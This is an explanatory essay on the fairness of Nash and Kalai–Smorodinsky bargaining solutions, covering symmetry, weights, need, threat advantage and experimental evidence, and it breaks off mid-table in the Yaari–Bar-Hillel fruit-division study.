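In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash wrote that symmetry "expresses equality of bargaining skill". This fits his idealized bargainers, who are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) then derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version published in 1953, symmetry means instead that the players have no relevant differences apart from their available strategies and their utility functions. A 2010 set of lecture slides, also titled *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, lists the same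 two differences.

On the first reading, symmetry is an empirical assumption, and it is false if B has better negotiators than A. An arbitrator would have little reason to care about it, since few people think that skill at bargaining entitles a group to a better policy. The second reading is more useful to an arbitrator, but it assumes that the feasible utilities and the disagreement point capture everything relevant. They don't show how many people belong to each group or what anyone has promised them, so an arbitrator who relies on symmetry is treating such facts as irrelevant.

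Harsanyi tried to derive symmetry from rationality, arguing that a rational bargainer won't expect an equally rational opponent to make larger concessions than he would make himself in a similar position. Thomas Schelling rejected this in "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory", an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling (1980) imagines two people who can have $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Their utilities are proportional to dollars, and they readily settle on $80 for one and $20 for the other. The second person accepted $20 because he expected the first to insist on $80, and the first expected him to accept. All their expectations were correct, so it is hard to identify an error by either of them.

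If the second person had demanded $50, both would have lost everything. They might have settled on 80 and 20 because those numbers were written on a blackboard, or because they had heard another pair divided the money that way. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent so that both people get something, and they need a clue to settle on the same one. An equal split is one such clue, and Schelling thought only observation could show how often people follow it rather than another.

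He also pointed out that equal opportunities can lead to an unequal agreement. Suppose each player can make a final offer by walking out through a turnstile, and a coin toss decides who starts nearer to it. Both have the same chance of winning the toss, but the winner leaves behind an offer that favours him, and the other has to accept it or get nothing.

Schelling's argument shows that we can't justify symmetry merely by pointing out that both parties are rational, so an arbitrator who wants to treat them equally needs a different reason. It doesn't show that the arbitrator should accept an 80–20 split.

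### Dropping symmetry

Without symmetry, Nash's other axioms allow a whole family of rules. A weighted Nash solution gives A a weight w between 0 and 1, gives B the rest, and uses the weights as exponents:

maximise g(A)^w × g(B)^(1 − w)

The ordinary Nash solution gives both groups a weight of 1/2. If A's weight is 3/4, a 1 percent increase in A's gain counts as much as a 3 percent increase in B's. Unlike the reciprocal-gain weights we calculated earlier, these weights are exponents, which have no units. We choose them in advance and use the same ones in every problem.

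Every rule in the family is scale-invariant, for the same reason as the ordinary Nash solution. If only P, R and lotteries between them are available, the probability of R is simply A's weight. With Q available as well, the results are less sensitive:

| A's weight | Choice | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | P with 1/2, Q with 1/2 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.2 to 0.67 | Q | 6 | 8 |
| 0.75 | Q with 3/4, R with 1/4 | 6.75 | 6 |
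| 0.9 | Q with 3/10, R with 7/10 | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | R | 9 | 0 |

Q is the best choice for a wide range of weights because it is at a sharp corner of the feasible set. An arbitrator who was unsure whether the groups deserved equal weights could often choose it anyway.

Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, explain why scale invariance leads to products but leaves the weights open. Multiplying someone's gains by 10 adds the same constant to the logarithm of every gain, so the differences between the logarithms don't change. If a rule is efficient and continuous, and satisfies a version of Nash's independence axiom that allows for ties, then scale invariance requires it to maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms. This is the same as maximising a weighted product of the gains. The weights can be any non-negative numbers. To make them equal, we have to add anonymity,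 a version of symmetry that also allows for ties.

Equal treatment can mean equal exponents even when utilities are not comparable, because changing the units of utility doesn't change the exponents. But the groups' preferences don't determine whether the exponents should be equal. Making them equal is a judgment about the groups, and an arbitrator who thinks A should count for more can choose unequal exponents without violating scale invariance.

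### Equal treatment with unequal weights

Equal treatment leads to equal weights in this argument only because the independence axiom is so strong. Nakada and Nakamura weaken it for cases where an arbitrator can't settle on one criterion, such as how much bargaining power each party has. One of their rules uses a range of weights and rejects an outcome only if some alternative has a larger weighted product for every weight in the range. If A's weight can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, the rule accepts every outcome on the line from Q to R between Q and (6.75, 6), including both endpoints.

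This rule treats the groups alike, since it allows B every weight it allows A. Yet because of the shape of the feasible set, it accepts outcomes that favour A. Even a rule that accepts every efficient outcome satisfies scale invariance and anonymity. Nakada and Nakamura prove that when such a rule is anonymous, it always accepts the ordinary Nash outcome, though it may accept others too.

Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, weakens independence differently, requiring it only between problems in which everyone's largest possible gain is equal. The resulting rules first express each gain as a share of the party's best gain, then set the weights separately for each outcome. Nakamura compares this to a planner who consults experts. Each expert evaluates an outcome using the weights that give it the lowest score, after allowing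 for how reasonable the expert finds those weights. The planner then adopts the highest of the experts' evaluations.

The Nash solution corresponds to a single expert who allows only equal weights, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to a single expert who considers all weights equally reasonable. The second expert scores Q at 0.67 by giving all the weight to A, whose share is smaller. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome both shares are 0.71, so the score is 0.71 whatever the weights.

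An expert who caps either group's weight at 70 percent chooses Q with probability 90 percent and R with probability 10 percent. The gains are then 6.3 and 7.2, between those of the two standard solutions. All three experts treat A and B alike. They disagree about how far to favour whichever group has the smaller share of its best gain, and neither symmetry nor scale invariance settles that.

### Splitting a group into three

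Even equal weights depend on how we count the parties. Suppose that A consists of three groups with identical preferences, and each now takes part separately. Every policy gives each of the three the utility it used to give A. The Nash solution multiplies four gains instead of two:

g(A) × g(A) × g(A) × g(B)

At Q this product is 1,728. The largest possible value, about 1,845, comes from adopting Q with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4. Each of the three groups then gains 6.75 and B gains 6. We would get the same outcome with two parties if A's weight were 3/4 and B's were 1/4, so treating the four parties equally gives A's side three times the weight of B's.

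Splitting A in two would not change the outcome, since A's weight of 2/3 still selects Q. Splitting A into nine would raise its gain to 8.1 and leave B with 2.4. If B split into nine instead, A's gain would fall to 3 and B's would rise to 9.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (6.35, 7.06) however many identical groups A splits into. Each group has the same largest possible gain as A had before, so the same outcome still gives everyone an equal fraction of their largest possible gain. This protects B from an opponent who registers the same interest three times, but it also means a million people with identical preferences have no more influence than one person.

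Neither response is right in every case. If the three groups have separate members and were mistakenly counted as one party, B has little reason to object when they get more weight. B has good reason to object if A's leaders have simply sent three delegations. The utilities are the same in both cases, so an axiom about utilities can't be used to distinguish them. Someone has to decide which groups count as parties before applying either solution.

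### Comparisons that are meaningful but unknown

So far, we have defended equal treatment without supposing that one group's utility can be larger than another's. In *Fair Bargains* (1999), Mariotti instead assumes that comparisons between people make sense but that we usually can't discover the right scales. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who liken such comparisons to statements about the past. There is a fact about whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, even if nobody will ever learn it.

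Suppose an arbitrator must decide how long a trumpeter and a drummer may each play. Mariotti holds that if the arbitrator knew the trumpeter gained twice as much from playing as the drummer, he should use this information. If he doesn't know how their gains compare, he should at least avoid an outcome that would turn out unfair once somebody supplied the correct scales for comparing their utilities.

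Mariotti's test of unfairness comes from the philosopher Patrick Suppes and from Sen. One outcome is better than another if everyone gains more from it, either as it stands or after people swap gains. For example, gains of (3, 8) are better than gains of (7, 2), because swapping the first pair gives (8, 3), which is larger for both people. Swaps are allowed because the test is meant to ignore who gets which gain. To apply it, we must judge whose gain is larger, but not by how much.

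The requirement is weak enough for both utilitarians and egalitarians to accept, since when the utilities are on the correct scales, no outcome beats the ones they choose. Sen described it as the common element in their views.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail this test. Suppose that, to make the groups' units comparable, we should have multiplied A's numbers by 1.2.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain |
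|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | 7.62 | 7.06 |
| Q | 7.2 | 8 |
| Q with the places swapped | 8 | 7.2 |

The last row is better than the first for both groups. An arbitrator who chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would have rejected an alternative in which the larger of the two gains and the smaller are both greater.

No outcome can beat Q in this way. Swapping two gains doesn't change their product, so an outcome that beat Q would need a larger product, but Q has the largest product whatever we multiply A's numbers by.

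Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule with this guarantee. For any other efficient outcome, we can find units in which the Nash outcome beats it. The table lists some of the alternatives, their gains in the original units, and the range of multipliers for A's numbers at which Q beats each one.

| Outcome | Gains of A and B | Q beats it if the correct multiplier is |
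|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 10 | above 1.67 |
| R | 9, 0 | below 0.89 |
| Egalitarian outcome in the original units | 6.55, 6.55 | between 1.09 and 1.22 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | 6.35, 7.06 | between 1.18 and 1.26 |
| Nash outcome with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 | 6.75, 6 | between 1 and 1.19 |

The last row is not evidence against splitting A into three parties. With four parties in total, the parties can trade places in more ways, and the four-party Nash outcome passes the test on every scale. Mariotti's theorem assumes that the list of parties is already fixed.

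One might object that the swapped outcome, (8, 7.2), isn't always available, and that an outcome nobody can choose shouldn't matter. Mariotti answers that we can apply the test only when the groups could swap gains at the outcome the rule chose. The Nash solution is still the only scale-invariant rule that passes this weaker test.

The theorem also doesn't require Nash's independence axiom, which Mariotti considers a principle of rational choice rather than fairness. It doesn't require lotteries either. If the groups had to adopt P, Q or R outright, Q would still be the only choice that passes on every scale.

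### Is this a way of avoiding comparisons?

An arbitrator can calculate the Nash solution without comparing people's utilities, but Mariotti's reason for choosing it depends on such a comparison. In the example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is unfair because B's gain of 8 at Q is larger than A's gain of 7.62. Someone who agrees with Arrow that such comparisons have no meaning can't use this argument, because in their view no multiplier is correct and so there is no hidden unfairness to guard against.

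The history of the test supports the same conclusion. Suppes's original 1966 version did not compare utilities between people. Sen showed that it could conflict with the Pareto principle and repaired it by requiring anyone who imagines being in another person's position to adopt that person's preferences. Mariotti relies on the repaired version.

Schelling argued that the Nash solution makes sense only if utilities are incommensurable in principle. If comparing them is possible but difficult, he thought, an arbitrator should try to measure utility in some other way or adopt a convention for comparing it, rather than avoid the difficulty with a theory that assumes utilities can't be compared.

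Mariotti's theorem partly answers this by giving an arbitrator who believes in comparisons a reason to use the Nash solution if he knows nothing about the correct scales. But arbitrators usually know something about them. Against all feasible alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome fails the test only if the correct multiplier for A's numbers is between about 1.11 and 1.29. An arbitrator with good evidence that the multiplier is about 3 could choose that outcome without breaking the rule against being beaten.

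Such an arbitrator might also want a solution to do more than pass the test. With a multiplier of 3, Q gives A a gain of 18 and B a gain of 8. An egalitarian would want to move towards P, and a utilitarian, as we saw earlier, would choose R. The Nash solution passes the test on this scale, but neither of them would choose it. Its advantage is that it passes on all scales, which matters less as the arbitrator rules out more scales.

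Mariotti limits the argument to disputes in which the disagreement point is morally relevant, cardinal utilities are available, and only utility needs to count. In these disputes, the Nash solution is best understood as a safeguard against mistaken interpersonal utility comparisons.

### No individual priorities

A later axiom uses the idea of trading places without ranking the outcomes. Rachmilevitch (2021), in *No individual priorities and the Nash bargaining solution*, requires that if a rule selects a list of gains and a reordering of that list is also available, the two lists must be identical. With two parties, if (y, x) is also available, a rule may select (x, y) only if x and y are equal, because otherwise the choice would give priority to one person.

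Rachmilevitch proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies this axiom and never selects the disagreement point. Efficiency follows from these conditions and doesn't have to be assumed.

In the example with a multiplier of 1.2, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (7.62, 7.06). The swapped outcome, (7.06, 7.62), is also feasible, so the rule gives A priority. The Nash solution never does this, because swapping the two gains leaves their product unchanged and only one feasible outcome has the largest product. The swapped outcome is therefore feasible only if the two gains are equal.

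The axiom can be restated in terms of the risk limits from Zeuthen's theory, although it looks like another comparison because it treats two groups' gains as the same size. If two outcomes have the same product of gains, and both groups gain from each, we can always find units in which one outcome is the other with the groups' gains swapped. Equal products also mean that A would run the same risk of breakdown to get the first outcome as B would to get the second. Combined with scale invariance, the axiom therefore forbids a rule from selecting either outcome when the other is available and the groups' risk limits are equal.

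On this interpretation, Rachmilevitch's axiom relies on the assumption that groups willing to run equal risks have equally strong claims. It doesn't need Mariotti's assumption that there is a correct scale. Someone who thinks A's claim is stronger because A depends on the assistant will reject the assumption about equal risks.

Any two-party rule that satisfies Nash's independence and symmetry axioms also satisfies this one, and so gives no one priority. Suppose that such a rule selects (x, y), with x and y unequal, although (y, x) is feasible. Remove every outcome whose swapped version isn't feasible. Both (x, y) and (y, x) remain, so by independence the rule must still select (x, y). But the remaining set is symmetric, so symmetry requires equal gains, which contradicts the selection of (x, y).

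Rachmilevitch also shows that, with two parties, his axiom is equivalent to a weaker version of itself combined with symmetry. Dictatorial rules, such as the rule that always selects A's favourite policy, satisfy the weaker version but violate symmetry.

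## Is a bargain fair if it ignores need and takes the fallback as given?

A rich party and a destitute one can make mirror-image choices among lotteries. The symmetry axiom then requires an arbitrator to treat them alike, although many people would think the destitute party has a stronger claim. Some economists and philosophers therefore object that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave out facts that fairness depends on, even if these solutions avoid interpersonal comparisons.

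### Caution and poverty

In the earlier cake example, one person is risk-neutral and the other's utility is the square root of his share. The Nash solution gives the second person only 1/3 of the cake, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him about 38 percent. If he were more risk-averse, with utility equal to the fourth root of his share, he would get 20 percent under the Nash solution and about 28 percent under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

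INET notes that, other things being equal, the Nash solution always gives less to the person with the more sharply curved utility function. His caution may explain why he would settle for less, but INET questions whether it justifies giving him less. INET also acknowledges that defenders can reply that the result follows from Nash's axioms, so we should first judge those axioms on their own merits.

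The result is harder to accept if the caution comes from poverty. Suppose a woman with savings of $1 million and a man with no savings must agree on how to divide $100. They have the same attitude to money, since each person's utility is the square root of their total wealth. But $100 is such a small addition to her savings that her utility rises almost in proportion to her share, while his is the square root of his share. This is the cake problem again, so he gets a third of the money under the Nash solution. If he had some savings, he would do better:

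| His savings | His share under the Nash solution | His share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $47.68 | $47.86 |
| $10 | $41.85 | $43.41 |
| Nothing | $33.33 | $38.20 |

The rows differ only in how poor he is. Under the Nash solution, he loses out because he is less willing than she is to risk a breakdown. If they are about to split the money equally and she demands $60, she would accept up to a 17 percent risk of breakdown to get it, while he would accept only 11 percent to keep his $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, he loses out because the first dollars matter so much to him. Half the money gives him 71 percent of his largest possible gain but gives her only 50 percent of hers, so equalising the percentages means moving money to her.

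An arbitrator who knows only how the two bargainers rank lotteries over the money can't tell whether a cautious bargainer is poor or merely timid. One who cares about the difference needs other information. Luce and Raiffa accepted that interpersonal comparisons had not always had a rigorous meaning, but thought a theory that excluded them might be "departing too far from reality in certain contexts" (quoted by INET).

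But not every comparison helps the poor. Suppose the square roots measure both people's welfare on a common scale, so that we can also apply the rules that need comparable units.

| Rule | Share of the person with no savings |
|---|---|
| Nash | $33.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $38.20 |
| Egalitarian | A quarter of a cent |
| Utilitarian | $100 |

The whole $100 would raise the rich woman's utility by only 0.05, and a quarter of a cent would raise the poor man's by the same amount, so the egalitarian solution gives her almost all the money. The utilitarian solution gives him all of it, but only because each dollar adds more to his utility than to hers. It would work against him if a disability made money less useful to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes taxing disabled people for the benefit of others as a typical result of utilitarian policies.

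An arbitrator who favours a bargainer because he is worse off has to compare levels of welfare, or some substitute such as income. The egalitarian solution compares only gains over the fallback, so it can neglect need more than the two scale-invariant solutions, which supposedly make no interpersonal comparisons.

### Wages when the alternative is starvation

The poor man in this example risked only missing a windfall. Sen described a harsher case in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. When there is unemployment, workers may accept very low wages and bad conditions because their only alternative is to starve. INET uses this case to object that the Nash solution measures gains from the status quo without considering whether the status quo is fair.

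Suppose a day's work produces $100. The employer's utility is proportional to the money left after paying the wage, and the worker's utility is the square root of the worker's income.

| Situation | Nash wage | Kalai–Smorodinsky wage |
|---|---|---|
| The worker has no other source of income | $33.33 | $38.20 |
| The worker could claim an unemployment benefit of $40 | $68.14 | $68.32 |
| The worker has no other income, and the employer could hire someone else for $10 | $3.33 | $3.82 |

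The work is the same in each row. The benefit doubles the Nash wage even though the worker takes the job and never claims the benefit. When the employer can hire someone else for $10, it is sure of keeping $90, so the two sides have only $10 to bargain over.

A wage of $3.33 may be an accurate prediction, but prescribing it relies on the worker's agreement, which shows only that $3.33 is better than starving. Both solutions divide the gains from the job evenhandedly by their own standards, but an evenhanded division of the last $10 does not address objections to how the employer came to be sure of the other $90.

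One could object to the bargain by comparing how well off the worker and the employer are, but we can't do that with utilities that have an arbitrary zero. One could also argue that nobody should have to bargain under the threat of starvation. An arbitrator could act on this by treating the worker as if they received the $40 benefit, and then apply either solution without comparing anyone's utility. Someone would still have to choose the $40, and neither solution helps with that choice.

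### Braithwaite's musicians and Rawls's reply

In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed using bargaining theory to settle moral disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to an ethical problem. The published version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite 1955), considers two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturb each other when they play. Braithwaite's method, which owed more to Raiffa than to Nash, gave the trumpeter 26 evenings for every 17 it gave the pianist.

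John Rawls discussed this result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The trumpeter gets more evenings because he would rather both of them played at once than neither, while the pianist prefers silence to the noise. The trumpeter can therefore threaten to play every evening, and the pianist has no equally good threat. Rawls then imagined a drummer who doesn't care whether his neighbour, a violinist, plays or not. By the same reasoning, it would be fair for him to drum as often as he liked.

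Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He thought Braithwaite had taken the musicians' preferences and circumstances as given, but needed to establish a morally acceptable starting point first.

The objection also applies to both scale-invariant solutions, because a group can gain from a threat without carrying it out. In the running example, suppose that B could disable systems that A already uses, without any loss to itself. A's utility would then be −30 instead of 0 if the groups failed to agree. The available policies are the same, but the Nash solution moves from Q to P, B's favourite, and A's utility falls from 6 to 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes a lottery that selects P with a probability of about 35 percent and Q otherwise, which lowers A's utility from 6.35 to 3.91.

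Under the Nash solution, A's gain consists entirely of avoiding harm that B threatened to do. A appears to do well because, measured from −30, it gains 30, while B gains only 10.

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to the wider project of deriving justice from bargains between self-interested parties, which he called "justice as mutual advantage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the fallback reflects each party's strength without an agreement, there is little room for redistribution. The strong will accept nothing worse than they could get alone. If B could get a utility of 10 without A's cooperation, the two groups would have nothing to bargain over, and B would owe A nothing however much A needed the assistant. Barry thought a theory with this result fails even a minimal standard of impartiality.

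### Facts that utilities leave out

An arbitrator could correct the fallback and learn how the parties' utilities compare, yet still lack facts that matter to justice. Roemer (1986), in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice*, objected to using bargaining theory because it describes each alternative only by the utilities it gives people, so an arbitrator who relies on it can't consider what anyone actually receives.

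The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the charge with a prize that the parties can't divide. In one version, the prize is a one-dollar bill, whoever wins it. In another, the prize is $1 if one party wins and $10 if the other does. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions prescribe a fair coin toss in both versions, as they do for Roemer's silver dollar and Rolls-Royce. In the second version, the toss gives one party an expected 50 cents and the other an expected $5.

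A coin toss may be fair even when the prizes are unequal, for instance if the two people have equal claims to a chance of winning. But an arbitrator might want to favour the person with the smaller prize, or to award the $10 because it does more good. To choose among these options, the arbitrator has to know that the prizes differ, and can't learn this from the utilities.

Economists who study fair allocation keep track of the goods each person receives, and one of their standards is that nobody should prefer another person's bundle to their own. An arbitrator can meet this standard by giving everyone the same budget and letting them trade at market prices. Nobody then envies anyone else's bundle, because they could have bought it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we couldn't pick out this outcome from a list of utilities.

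Splitting the cake equally between the two people passes the no-envy test. The Nash division fails it because the risk-averse person gets one third and would prefer the other person's two thirds. We can therefore criticise the Nash division without comparing utilities or knowing how cautious he is, as long as we look at the slices.

An egalitarian who shares Robbins's doubts can instead use the no-envy test, which compares shares rather than utilities. But equal shares also ignore need, since someone with an expensive illness gets no more than anyone else. The test doesn't help in the running example either, because A and B live under the same policy and have no bundles to exchange.

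The utilities leave out other facts besides need. In an example that INET takes from a textbook by Hargreaves Heap and Varoufakis, two tourists with identical utility functions are walking together on a Greek island when one finds a $100 bill. Only the other has the passport needed to exchange it. The Nash solution gives each of them half, but both might think the finder deserves more. INET adds that many inheritance laws divide an estate equally, even if one heir is needier than the others. Here people set need aside because they think the heirs have equal claims.

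These examples count against utilitarianism as much as against the Nash solution. We could know exactly how much each tourist would enjoy the money and still not know who found it. Roemer's charge is therefore a reason to doubt that any rule based only on utilities can determine what is fair, rather than a reason to replace scale-invariant rules with rules that compare utilities.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, broadly agreed with Roemer's criticisms of bargaining theory but disagreed with him about a theorem in the same paper that connects equality of resources with equality of welfare. Roemer thought the theorem's axioms committed people to a reductionist and determinist view. Scanlon replied that they do so only if every theory that judges outcomes by welfare does.

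### Gauthier's starting point

Need, desert and an acceptable starting point are moral ideas, and people disagree about them. Contractarians, who ground morality in agreements that individuals have reason to make, try to do without such ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Gauthier and the economist Ken Binmore do so because they are sceptical about moral reasons in general, while the philosopher Michael Moehler does so because he is concerned with how deeply people in modern societies disagree.

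In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier answers Rawls's objection about threats by excluding gains from predation and coercion from the bargainers' starting point. B's ability to disable A's systems therefore wouldn't count. A's fallback would remain 0, and the groups would divide their gains as if B had never made the threat.

Correcting the fallback doesn't require interpersonal comparisons, so Gauthier can do it and still claim that his theory avoids them. To find out whether B's threat makes A worse off, we compare A's utility with what it would be in B's absence, and both numbers are on A's scale.

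It is less clear that a self-interested B would accept the correction, because B has an effective threat and would get less by giving it up. Gauthier argued that coerced agreements don't last, because people don't willingly keep them. That gives B a good reason to give up the threat if B needs A's continuing cooperation, but a weaker one if B can repeat the threat whenever A stops complying.

The correction doesn't help Sen's worker either, because the employer didn't cause the worker's hunger and would leave the worker no worse off by walking away. Gauthier's theory therefore still avoids interpersonal utility comparisons, but it is still open to the objection that it ignores need.

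### Moehler's floor of basic needs

In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, Moehler (2010) tries to address both problems with a minimum standard of living. He accepts that the ordinary Nash solution can't keep people cooperating when they interact repeatedly, and that it conflicts with common moral intuitions about distribution. To deal with the instability, he first brings everyone up to the minimum. The parties then divide what is left according to their bargaining power.

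Moehler answers the objection from moral intuitions by limiting the principle to situations in which moral reasoning comes down to each person's pursuit of their own ends. He argues that rational people would choose it in Rawls's original position, an imagined setting in which they agree on principles without knowing who they will be. In his later book *Contractarianism*, he argues that under certain conditions this kind of theory is the only defensible approach to morality that can secure lasting peaceful cooperation.

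Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone*, examine the version in Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018). That version concerns conflicts in which the parties share no conventions or moral ideals to settle the matter and will fight if they can't agree. His bargainers are prudent and strongly prefer peace. But Moehler argues that people who lack the necessities of life will use violence to get them, so even the stronger party has a selfish reason to accept the floor.

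Messina and Wiens deny that self-interest gives the stronger party such a reason. Suppose the parties are dividing $100 and each needs $20 to live. Fighting would leave the stronger party with $40 and the weaker with $10. The Nash solution gives them $65 and $35, so the weaker party already has enough, and the stronger has no reason to offer more.

Now suppose fighting would leave the stronger party with $70 and the weaker with nothing. The Nash solution gives the weaker party only $15, so the floor changes the outcome.

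| Outcome | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | $70 | $0 |
| Ordinary Nash solution | $85 | $15 |
| With the floor, as Messina and Wiens calculate it | $65 | $35 |
| With the weaker party's fallback set at $20 | $75 | $25 |

They calculate that the stronger party would get less under the floor than by fighting, so the weaker party's threat of violence can't make it rational for the stronger party to accept the floor. They prove that this holds whenever the ordinary Nash solution leaves the weaker party without enough to live on.

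The proof depends on how they apply the floor. They set aside $20 for the weaker party and then divide the remaining $80 as if that party's fallback were a further $20, which counts the same need twice. Moehler's principle requires that opponents be able to start from their minimum standards of living. We could also meet that requirement by raising the weaker party's fallback to $20 and dividing the whole $100, as in the last row. The stronger party then gets $75, which is better than fighting. So if the weaker party would fight rather than accept $15, it is rational for the stronger party to accept the floor after all.

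The reply has limits, because the floor would fail against a strong enough opponent. If fighting would give the stronger party $85, no division of $100 could match that and still leave $20 for the weaker party, who most needs the floor in such cases.

Messina and Wiens have another objection that doesn't depend on this calculation. In Moehler's model, the parties coordinate on a principle without negotiating over it, and many principles would work. Suppose each expects the other to insist on a fixed division of 3/8 and 5/8. If both prefer their shares to fighting, neither can gain by departing from the division, even if the Nash solution would give the first party three quarters. Schelling made a similar point with his bargainers who settle on $80 and $20. Self-interest may give people a reason to coordinate without giving them a reason to choose a rule that reflects bargaining power, with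 or without a floor.

Formally, the floor can preserve the claim to avoid comparisons. If the minimum is a bundle of food, shelter and medicine, each party assigns that bundle a utility on their own scale. Changing the scale changes this number along with all the others, so the Nash solution with a floor is still scale-invariant and gives the same division of goods.

But someone has to decide what the minimum is for each person. Moehler assumes that members of society agree on what a minimum standard of living includes and how to measure it. A person who needs insulin may require more than a healthy person to reach the same standard, and judging that the two are then equally provided for is an interpersonal comparison. It compares needs instead of utilities, so Robbins's doubts about other people's feelings don't apply to it directly. Moehler's theory still depends on a shared measure of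 how well people are doing, even though it is designed for people who share very few standards.

Moehler also drops the floor in extreme scarcity, applying the ordinary Nash solution when both parties are below the minimum and the goods in dispute can't bring both up to it. Two people who each need $20 and have only $30 to divide would bargain over it according to their power. That may be a realistic account of what desperate people do, but it gives the weaker person no protection.

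### Binmore and the evolution of comparisons

Binmore defends bargaining as a foundation for ethics but drops the claim that it should avoid comparing people's utilities. In his 2009 paper, he agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little or no content if nobody could make such comparisons. He thinks people do make them, and that social evolution explains how.

Binmore (2007) argues that everyday fairness norms share a common structure, which Rawls's original position captures in a stylised form. People in the original position must reach an agreement without knowing whether they will belong to group A or group B, so they have to weigh being a member of A under one policy against being a member of B under another. Anyone who can do this consistently has an exchange rate between A's utility and B's. Binmore thinks that members of a society come to share such rates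 because they learn them from the same culture.

Given a shared rate, Binmore favours one of Kalai's proportional solutions. Rawls reached a broadly egalitarian conclusion by adding moral and psychological assumptions about people behind the veil. Binmore wants to reach a broadly egalitarian conclusion for people who follow only their own interests and cannot be forced to keep an agreement.

In *Natural Justice* (2005), Binmore also explains where the rates come from. If people face the same kind of dispute for long enough, evolution adjusts the rates until the proportional solution gives the same result as the Nash solution. In the running example, A and B would come to treat 6 units of A's utility as equal to 8 of B's, and both rules would select Q. This rate matches the weights that Harsanyi and Shapley derived from the Nash outcome.

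Shapley's weights applied only to a single problem, but in Binmore's account people keep using the same weights in the next one. If the policy with gains of (9, 7) were added, the groups would therefore stay at Q until their norms adjusted, although the Nash solution would move at once. The interpersonal comparison is then a social fact that an observer could discover by watching how the groups settle disputes.

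Binmore's theory therefore gives up the claim that scale-invariant solutions avoid interpersonal comparisons of utility. It explains why a rule that needs no comparisons might give the same results as one that relies on them, but the results match only after a long adjustment to a stable set of disputes. When circumstances change, the two rules give different results, and Binmore expects people's sense of fairness to follow the rule that relies on comparisons.

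It is harder to show that the learned rates deserve respect. Suppose A and B had learned their rates while B could disable A's systems. At the Nash outcome under that threat, A gained 30 and B gained 10, so the groups would have learned to treat a gain of 3 for A as equal to a gain of 1 for B. If B then lost the ability to make the threat, the same proportion would give A 8 and B about 2.67. A would get more than the 6 it would have had if B had never been able to threaten it, and B would get less because of a threat it could no longer make. Neither group's need for the assistant would have affected the division.

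Binmore can reply that he is explaining why people find certain divisions fair, and that he doesn't believe in a moral standard outside such norms. A society might also have learned rates that favour people in need, just as many survey respondents favour them when asked to divide goods. But if employers and hungry workers have bargained for generations and come to regard $3.33 as a fair day's wage, Binmore's theory can explain their agreement but gives an outsider no ground for telling them they are wrong.

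## Do people's judgments of fairness follow scale invariance?

Binmore expects people's sense of fairness to follow rules that compare one person's utility with another's. Researchers have tested a similar idea by changing how much one person benefits from each unit of a good and checking whether people then favour a different division. If people's judgments are scale-invariant, the division they favour should stay the same.

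### Dividing fruit by vitamins

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two people, Jones and Smith. Both want the fruit only for a vitamin, and more of it is better. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. They can't trade afterwards.

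The avocados are useless to Jones, so the dispute is over the grapefruit. If Jones gets 8 of them and Smith gets everything else, each takes in 800 milligrams. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution prescribes this division if neither gets any fruit without an agreement, because 800 milligrams is two thirds of the 1,200 that each could get from the whole shipment. The maximin rule, which makes the smaller intake as large as possible, prescribes it too and here coincides with the egalitarian solution. The Nash solution gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, so he takes in 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. Of 163 respondents, 82 percent gave Jones 8 grapefruit, and only 2 percent chose the Nash division.

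To separate the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from maximin, Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed only the amount Smith extracts from each fruit, reducing it to 20 milligrams. This just rescales Smith's possible intakes by a factor of 2/5, so every scale-invariant rule keeps its division. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Jones still gets 8 grapefruit and each person still gets two thirds of his maximum, but Jones now takes in 800 milligrams and Smith 320. Maximin gives Jones only 4 grapefruit, which brings both intakes to 400. Of 146 new respondents, 82 percent chose the maximin division.

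In a third version, Smith extracts only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so giving both men equal intakes leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit. The table gives the answers to all three versions. A dash marks a division that was not among the options.

| Grapefruit for Jones (Smith gets the rest and all the avocados) | Smith extracts 50 mg | Smith extracts 20 mg | Smith extracts 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
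| 2 | – | – | 38% |
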